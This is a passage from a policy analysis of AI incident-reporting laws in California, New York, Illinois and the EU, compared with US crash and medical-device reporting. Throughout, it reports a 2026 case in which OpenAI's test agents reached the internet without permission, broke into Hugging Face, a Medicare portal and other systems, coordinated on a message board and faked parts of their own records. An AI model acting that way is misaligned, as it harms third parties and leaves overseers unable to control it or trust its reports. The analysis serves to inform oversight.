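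McKernon and colleagues suggest registering any model that reaches 10²⁶ operations, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. The threshold for operations drops to 10²³ for models that specialise in fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that have been shown to make such work easier. DeepSeek-V3 falls below all three general thresholds, so it would qualify only if somebody had already demonstrated a dangerous ability through the kind of testing that the registry is supposed to inform.

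New York's revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model and has nothing to sell yet. Although revenue is a reasonable way to judge which companies can afford the paperwork, it doesn't reliably identify those building something dangerous.

For a form like New York's, I think Casper and colleagues are right that wrongly including a company does it little harm. But that defence of thresholds doesn't address a dangerous model that the threshold misses.

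It also fails when companies that meet the threshold have to do more than file a form. Suppose a threshold wrongly catches 100 companies. If each spends $5,000 on the filing, the mistake costs $500,000. If the threshold delays each company's product by three months, and each product earns $1 million a month, the mistake costs $300 million. Casper and colleagues accept that rules that block a release need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time.

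New York already requires large frontier developers to do more than file a form. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks, as Davis Polk notes, and share the cost of running the oversight scheme. McKernon and colleagues say their registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licences, restricted access and compulsory off switches as measures a government could later build on it. Their enforcement plan could also keep unregistered models off the market.

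EU law partly allows for the fact that a compute threshold can misclassify models. Developers of general-purpose models must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. The law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings further duties, but the developer can present evidence that it does not. New York could similarly keep a low threshold for registration but require evidence about a particular model before imposing anything that could delay its release.

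## Incident reports that developers must file

Officials can require companies to report incidents if they know which companies to ask. The EU has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. The laws already in force have produced few known reports, mainly because their definitions exclude, or may exclude, most of what went wrong in 2026.

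### The rules in four jurisdictions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report incidents. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires it. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out the details of the EU requirement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice |
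|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | "Critical safety incidents" | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Not confirmed | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
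| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law; yearly anonymised summary | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not confirmed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

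New York and Illinois give developers much less time to report incidents than California does. But Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that both states use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. Officials in New York and Illinois should therefore expect the same few reports, only sooner. Fischer and Presta also note that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

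For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. California's fine applies only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

An incident report filed in California can be very short. The reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists only four items for the form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An official could learn from such a report that something had gone wrong, but probably not why, and certainly not how often it happens.

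The Code of Practice requires much more. Its signatories must describe the chain of events, the harm and the model's part in it, and analyse the root cause. They must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also include any related patterns they have found, such as data on near misses, so a near miss reaches the AI Office only if a serious incident follows it.

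In the EU, Article 73 will separately require makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the harm occurred. The deadline is normally 15 days, but 10 for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The amendment that postponed the EU's database also delayed this duty, to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, if hiring software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, its maker has no duty under Article 73 to report it.

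### How California's definition excluded the Hugging Face breach

Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
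4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

The definition of catastrophic risk here is the same as in the law's whistleblower rules, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents it covers include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

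Some of SB 53's references to actual harm were added late. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) lists the amendments in the version of 5 September 2025, one of which limited certain categories "to those that actually result in harm". Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. One change instead broadened the bill by halving the death threshold for a catastrophic risk, which an earlier analysis by the California Assembly gives as more than 100.

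Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, and no published account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the breach below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the reporter that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill.

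The fourth category requires no injury, so whether it applies is less clear than the state's answer suggests. Some of the agents faked parts of their own records in a test that OpenAI designed to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. A lawyer could argue that 700 agents attacking a company together "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". But the fakes that METR found were small and obvious, and the agents may have been trying to fool an automated scorer more than the people monitoring them. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether the breach or any other incident of the past year met the threshold.

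A report on the breach would have added little to what the public knew. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so California's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company's public statement. The lack of reports on earlier warnings mattered more. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. If developers had been required to report any loss of control, and the team had recognised this as one, the state would have known by about 10 June, a month before the attack.

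Such a report might not have prevented anything, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but gives it no power to halt a test. The duty to report might still have helped by making somebody at OpenAI decide whether the event was serious enough, and perhaps by alerting the company's leaders to the agents' message board sooner.

Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires a developer to notify the victim. Even with a broader definition, OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach to California on time in August, and Services Australia might still not have learned of it until September.

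### Whether OpenAI had to report in Europe

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers and other commentators disagree on whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an event that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
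- serious harm to property or the environment.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report this breach but that similar future breaches may fall outside the law. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis doubts that this breach met the law's definition of a serious incident, and Fischer and Presta also think it arguably did not.

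The definition could support either view. If the agents exposed personal data, they might have caused a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. It is harder to say whether copying four private code repositories is "serious harm to property". The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. By that standard, OpenAI's report was due by about 25 July.

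*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers the agents' hacks. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack, which supports applying the exemption. However, some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI sells, and they did their damage on another company's live systems. A court would have to decide whether the exemption still covers a test that has spread to the internet.

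OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the case. The company had also not reported an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

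The AI Office followed up on OpenAI's report. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced that requests had covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, says the office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

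This follow-up matters more than the dispute over the definition. The EU can fine a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, so even a sparse or unnecessary report can lead officials to better evidence. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power to demand more than the developer chose to write.

### What officials have received

The best-known result of these laws is OpenAI's report to the AI Office, about an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. The public learned about the RubyGems case from outside researchers and about Google's break-ins from a newspaper.

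No critical safety incident report filed with California is publicly known. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for the state's reporting portal, tells developers and members of the public how to file confidentially but gives no count of reports. Because the reports are exempt from the public records law, outsiders can't tell whether the state has received any.

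From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office must review every developer's report but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the number of incidents in the summary may also depend on how much time its staff have.

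Readers could easily misread a total of zero. Dozens of agents could have escaped their limits that year without injuring anyone, or a developer could have failed to recognise a reportable event. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two companies that the reporting duty covered, OpenAI and xAI. More have probably crossed the threshold since, but if the total were one or two, readers might still be able to guess whose incident a summary described. That would give officials a reason to make the summary vaguer.

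The state could make the summary more useful without changing the law. It could publish how many developers have filed any reports and how long they took to discover each incident. It could also list the reports it judged to be below the threshold, which would show what the definition leaves out.

The most detailed assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Ziosi and twelve co-authors present the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and then verifies their claims. They call SB 53 a critical first step and expect California's early choices, including how it sorts information about incidents, to shape its policy for years, but they want the state to make sure it receives enough information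 on serious incidents.

Several people involved have an interest in the outcome. Since finishing their work on the report, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These interests do not make the assessment wrong, and the report mentions all three moves.

In the law's first year, incident reporting has so far relied more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, predicted this shortly after the law passed, warning that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, still considers compulsory transparency the right place to start,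 because technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The two positions are compatible, since a reporting law can be a sensible first step and still need a better definition and somebody to check the reports.

### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. The examples in this list come from the incidents of 2026:

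1. **Include near misses.** OpenAI would have had to consider reporting the warnings of May and June.
2. **Include training, evaluation and internal use.** This would settle the European dispute over whether a test is exempt.
3. **Require independent investigations of serious cases.** METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it.
4. **Make agents easier to trace.** Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but could not tell whose they were.
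5. **Specify which data developers must preserve.** OpenAI did not copy the agents' message board until a week after the attack.
6. **Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.** A developer's lawyers may otherwise advise it to write as little as possible.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons.** Wrongly connected tests led to break-ins at both Anthropic and Google.

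The first two recommendations solve different problems. California's form already includes a question about internal use, so the main obstacle to reporting there is the requirement of death, injury or catastrophe. In the EU, the research exemption may matter as much as the required level of harm. A legislature that adopted only one of the recommendations could therefore still let incidents go unreported under its own law.

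The seventh would also fix a weakness in how California handles incident reports. SB 53 lets officials share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention other developers. A company running the same faulty test might therefore hear nothing until the anonymised summary, and even that might not tell it anything useful.

OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. The company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it called on California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It wants developers to monitor for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

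The table compares three definitions, assuming a near-miss rule would cover any event that could plausibly have led to serious harm. The answers are judgements because neither proposal has final legal wording.

| Event in 2026 | SB 53 today | OpenAI's wording | A near-miss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the internet without permission (May) | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Agents take over OpenAI's own package server (July) | Probably not | No | Probably |
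| Hugging Face breach | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal breach | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 visa applications | No | No | Depends on the cut-off |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No | No | Depends on the cut-off |

OpenAI's wording would cover the two break-ins but probably none of the events that could have served as a warning of the first, because it focuses on harm to outsiders and those events mostly happened inside the company. It would still improve on current law, which doesn't entitle California to a report on either break-in.

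California may go further. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and independent testing, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would make the loss-of-control incidents of the past summer reportable. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that developers would have 24 hours to report an incident to the government, or one hour to tell an authority if lives were at imminent risk. The state would place evaluators inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to disclose information about an incident.

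Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that AB 1 would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change matters less for incident reports than covering loss of control that injures no one, because nobody died in the Hugging Face breach. The legislature can begin work on the bill in January.

### Objections to wider duties

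A state that asks for every near miss could receive far more reports than it can read. The first pass of Anthropic's wider search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts. One official working full time and spending ten minutes on each would need about 770 years to review them. Almost all of those flags were false alarms or minor events, and a serious incident could easily go unnoticed among them.

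The figures are a good argument against reporting raw alerts, but a weaker one against reporting near misses. Anthropic had already reduced the 9.2 million to a handful of serious cases, and a law can require developers to do this sorting before they report. Developers could report serious control incidents to the state individually and minor ones as totals. SB 53 already requires large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If that summary also gave the number of control incidents and the number of runs, California could calculate an incident rate, which almost no public database allows.

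The sorting would need checking, because a developer could classify an embarrassing case as minor. Officials could check it by asking for the full records of a random sample of cases. The legislature's analysts expected SB 53 to cost the emergency office perhaps a few million dollars a year, depending on how many staff it needs. Checking samples would add to that cost.

Another objection is that incident reports may create a security risk, since a detailed account of how an agent broke out may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned the legislature that criminals or foreign governments might steal developers' risk summaries from the state, and argued that the disclosures "could unintentionally make us less safe". The danger is real because hackers frequently target government offices.

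Secrecy rules that block public records requests don't prevent theft. SB 53 gives more protection by requiring the emergency office to limit access to reports on internal use to staff who need them. A first notice also doesn't need technical detail. The developer could keep the description of the flaw on its own systems and show it to officials there. Once the flaw is fixed, there is much less security reason for secrecy, and the state could publish a fuller account than its anonymised summary.

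The same trade groups objected to the deadline because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The final law lets a developer amend its report, which largely answers the objection. AB 1's 24-hour deadline would be harder to meet. OpenAI's first public statement, written a day after it linked its agents to the breach, gave a misleading impression of how the company had found out. Officials should treat a report made within a day as a warning and wait for later versions before drawing conclusions about causes. They should also be slow to punish honest mistakes in the first report.

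Developers will soon have to report the same incident to several authorities. From January 2027, a serious cyberattack by a developer's agents could require reports to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, to the AI Office within five days under the Code, and to California within 15 days. SB 53 partly addresses this duplication by letting California's emergency office recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, so that a developer that follows the federal rule also complies with California's. The law has no such provision for the rules of other states or the EU. But the three states use nearly the same definition of an incident, so they could agree on a common form that a developer would file once, by the earliest deadline.

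Congress could also end the duplication. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft of a federal law, not yet formally introduced, that would for three years override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. If the final version overrode the states' reporting duties without creating an equally broad federal one, it would save companies some paperwork but deprive officials of the reports.

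OpenAI's support for a stricter law has also made some people suspicious. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), suggested that large companies may be able to absorb costs that their competitors cannot. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused great cost and delay to its research.

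Those costs come mostly from monitoring and securing models, however, and a short incident report costs much less. Lawmakers could require all developers to report incidents and reserve the expensive duties for the largest. The threshold is still disputed. The trade groups complained in 2025 that SB 53 left out small companies with dangerous models, which is almost the opposite of the worry that the law burdens small companies. AB 1 would replace the revenue test with a spending test and apply its strictest rules to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, including those that the revenue test misses because they have nothing to sell.

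## Crash reports and medical-device reports

California's reporting law is less than a year old, so it can't yet show how useful mandatory reports are, but two older American schemes can. Car companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and makers of medical devices that contain AI report problems under rules from the 1990s. The crash reports have helped bring about recalls. The device reports have revealed much less, partly because the form is better suited to reporting a broken machine than a wrong prediction.

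### What car companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Before 2021, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it learned about crashes of automated cars from journalists, the police and companies that chose to report them, much as AI regulators learn about incidents now. Carmakers also filed quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to file these only if somebody had alleged a defect, and that the reports did not identify which cars had automation.

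NHTSA then issued a standing order to a list of named companies, 106 of them at present. It did not need a new law, because Congress had already given it the power to demand reports. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current triggers:

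| Report due | Automated driving | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Within five days of learning of the crash | A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except tow-aways |
| By the 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with any damage if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | No report |

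A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company doesn't have to decide whether the automation was at fault. It must also report crashes it has not verified, including those it knows of only from a news story or a lawsuit.

The form asks for the vehicle, the place and conditions, what the vehicle hit, the worst injury and a written account. NHTSA publishes the data every month. Companies may request confidentiality for only three fields: the automation version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account. An outsider looking for the cause of a crash would most want those three.

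In June 2025, NHTSA shortened the form and relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The one-day deadline had required companies to keep staff on call at weekends, yet NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies also called NHTSA directly about the worst crashes. California's AB 1 would give AI developers 24 hours to report, which is worthwhile only if an official is ready to act on the report that day.

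The amendment also ended the monthly statements in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report. This reduced paperwork but made the absence of a report harder to interpret. If a company has signed a statement that it knows of no crashes, a regulator who finds one can hold the company to that statement.

### What the reports led to

Between 16 June and 31 December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. NHTSA says that its discussions with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

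An earlier recall shows why minor crashes can be worth reporting. In May 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo announced a recall of 1,212 vehicles to correct software that had let them run into gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed. Nobody was hurt, so few of these collisions would have made the news, but the order required Waymo to report them. The order as amended in 2025 would still cover them, since it exempts minor damage mainly when another vehicle hits the automated one.

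The reporting duty has clearly changed how NHTSA enforces existing law, but its effect on new general rules is uncertain. In March 2026, almost five years after it issued the order, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, but it does not credit the crash reports for this. Several of its other recent proposals would remove obstacles for the industry, such as the requirement for windscreen wipers in vehicles with no human driver.

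Crash reporting has also been cheap. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours and that the whole scheme costs companies about $2.4 million a year in labour, or roughly $250 a report. The total may be too high, because it assumes 9,574 reports a year, including updates, while the crashes reported in the second half of 2025 amount to a yearly pace of about 2,400. These figures support the argument in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that reporting systems for AI would not necessarily need massive new spending. An AI incident could still cost much more to write up than a crash if somebody first has to work through an agent's transcripts.

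### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed a report with NHTSA on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. The omission hid the clearest fault in the software, and anyone reading the report would have assumed that another driver had caused the whole accident. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision.

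In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to provide extra information about its operations, including the miles its cars drove. The penalty was about 1% of the current $139 million maximum for a related series of violations. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California had already imposed a more damaging sanction in October 2023, when it suspended the company's permits for driverless cars.

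The case shows that a reporting duty can have consequences, but that a regulator needs another source to check reports against. California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. The dragging also happened on a public street, injured a woman and was captured on video. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own test, there may be no outside witness.

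NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects proposals to independently verify each report because doing so would delay the first warning. NHTSA instead compares reports with police records, news stories and customer complaints. An AI regulator would have fewer such records, which strengthens the case for checking samples of developers' logs.

### Why the raw counts mislead

NHTSA's first release of crash data, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving vehicles with driver-assistance systems. Tesla reported 273 of them and Honda 90, but these counts don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous.

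Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer without such technology may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA also does not collect the number of vehicles each company has on the road or the miles they drive.

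Suppose carmaker A's customers drive a billion miles with driver assistance and have 500 reportable crashes, and A learns of 90% of them. Carmaker B's customers drive 200 million miles with driver assistance and have 200 reportable crashes, and B learns of 30% of them.

| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Crashes reported | 450 | 60 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.45 | 0.30 |

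A reports seven and a half times as many crashes as B, although B's customers crash twice as often per mile. A still has the higher reported crash rate after dividing by miles driven, because it learns of a much larger share of its customers' crashes.

In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage reporting to the order. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not a way to compare companies, and noted that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. But it has been planning a permanent regulation to replace the order. That regulation might require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled, according to an official description quoted in Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. NHTSA was still drafting the rule in July 2026.

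### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Driverless taxis avoid part of this problem because their operators monitor the whole fleet and learn of almost every crash. Operators still need to disclose their mileage, which Waymo does voluntarily. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, used its mileage figures in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They compared the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities, on similar types of road.

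Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%), and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types studied.

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers increased the human crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about a third lower, but a 96% reduction would still be about 94%.

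The study is too small to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The US had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, or only 0.7 over the distance in the study. Waymo also employs the researchers and has an obvious interest in the result. However, anyone can check the crashes against the public record, so the main things readers have to take on trust are the mileage and the choice of comparison. A separate study by Waymo and researchers from the insurer Swiss Re looked at insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than would be expected from human drivers.

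This is probably the best example of how a reporting duty can inform a debate about AI safety. The result required both the government's crash reports and the company's mileage. A regulator that collected both could make the same calculation for every operator, including those less eager to publish.

### Reports on medical devices

Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

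In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two kinds of product, laboratory systems that identify microbes and app-based blood glucose monitors, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). They write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but their table shows this is wrong, since the four largest product categories add up to only 82%.

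Babic and colleagues avoid calling these two products dangerous, because people may use them more than other devices, or their makers may report problems more diligently. Some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports also leave out basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. The classifications can be wrong too. The database lists two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but the reports attribute neither to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

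The main problem, which better form-filling would not solve, is that some software failures can't be seen in any single case. Suppose software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from that case whether the software failed, because it also gave the patient a 20% chance of being healthy. If it gives the same 80% to a hundred patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly miscalibrated. But perhaps no single doctor sees enough of those patients to notice, and none of the hundred cases looks like a malfunction.

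Software can also perform worse without malfunctioning. A hospital may start using a tool on patients unlike those in its training data, or the link between symptoms and disease may change. Babic and colleagues point out that neither change is a reportable event. They propose that manufacturers report every three months on any substantial change to the training data or to the setting where doctors use the device. They also want checks on whether a device gives similar patients similar results.

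### How many recalls the reports anticipated

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that regulators in 18 European countries had published.

| Devices | Number | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
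| With a report or notice in either source | 77 | 21 | 27% |
| With neither | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

A device with a report or notice was ten times as likely to be recalled as one without. Yet only 49% of the 43 recalled devices had an entry in either source, close to the half assumed in the earlier worked example of what a record is worth, and only 14 had one in MAUDE. Another 56 devices had entries but were never recalled. These figures may overstate how well the databases predict recalls, because some reports could have followed a recall rather than preceded it.

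Recalls were also more common among devices that went on sale without a clinical performance study (7.8%) than among those that had one (2.6%). After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices, the gap was much smaller and too uncertain to rely on. It would still be sensible for a regulator to keep test results and incident reports together, so that officials can see which products reached the market with little evidence behind them.

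As part of modernising its databases, the FDA launched a single system, AEMS, in March 2026 and planned to move device reports into it in May. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), users should be able to sort the reports, draw charts and search back to 1986, whereas MAUDE offers only the past decade. This should make patterns easier to spot, but better search tools can't supply a date that nobody entered or the number of patients who used a device. The FDA has also asked for advice on regulating devices that use generative AI, and Stanford HAI lists a reply from October 2026.

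### What would work for general-purpose AI

The most useful feature of the crash order may be its reporting trigger. A company has to report if the system was on and somebody was hurt, whatever the cause. Device makers have to judge whether their product may have contributed to the harm, and AI developers in California have to judge whether an incident meets a complicated definition of catastrophe. A rule for AI agents could instead depend on plain facts, such as whether an agent entered a computer system without permission or used a login that nobody had given it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach however much damage it did.

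In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues studied reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. They recommend that mandatory AI reporting start with a narrow set of severe events, that a voluntary channel collect the rest, and that the mandatory set widen as the regulator gains experience.

NHTSA began by requiring reports of every crash with automated driving, then used four years of experience to drop the kinds that had seldom led to follow-up. California, by contrast, started with a narrow requirement and has no publicly known reports, so it has little experience to guide a revision. NHTSA's approach worked partly because there were few automated cars in 2021. An AI regulator could keep the number of reports manageable by first imposing a broad duty on a few developers and narrowing it later.

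Exposure is harder to define for AI than for cars. Miles on city streets are fairly similar, but a conversation may be a request for a recipe or a day's work by an agent with access to a bank account. Developers could report the number of runs in which an agent had live internet access, which would at least suit the incidents of 2026. There is also no human benchmark comparable to police crash records, because nobody records how often office workers break into another organisation's website to finish a task. A regulator might have to compare each model with its predecessor instead.

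The contrast between taxis and private cars also applies to AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is like Waymo, while the developer of an open-weight model is more like a carmaker whose vehicles send back no data. A regulator therefore could not fairly compare their report counts.

Many harms from chatbots are closer to the miscalibrated diagnosis than to a crash. If a model gives slightly worse career advice to women, no single user is likely to notice, so the regulator would never receive an incident report. The quarterly updates that Babic and colleagues propose would suit this kind of harm better, if developers had to test for it. Recalls as slow as those in Ren and colleagues' study would also come too late for AI models that developers soon replace. Half of the recalled devices in that study had been authorised for more than 458 days before the recall.

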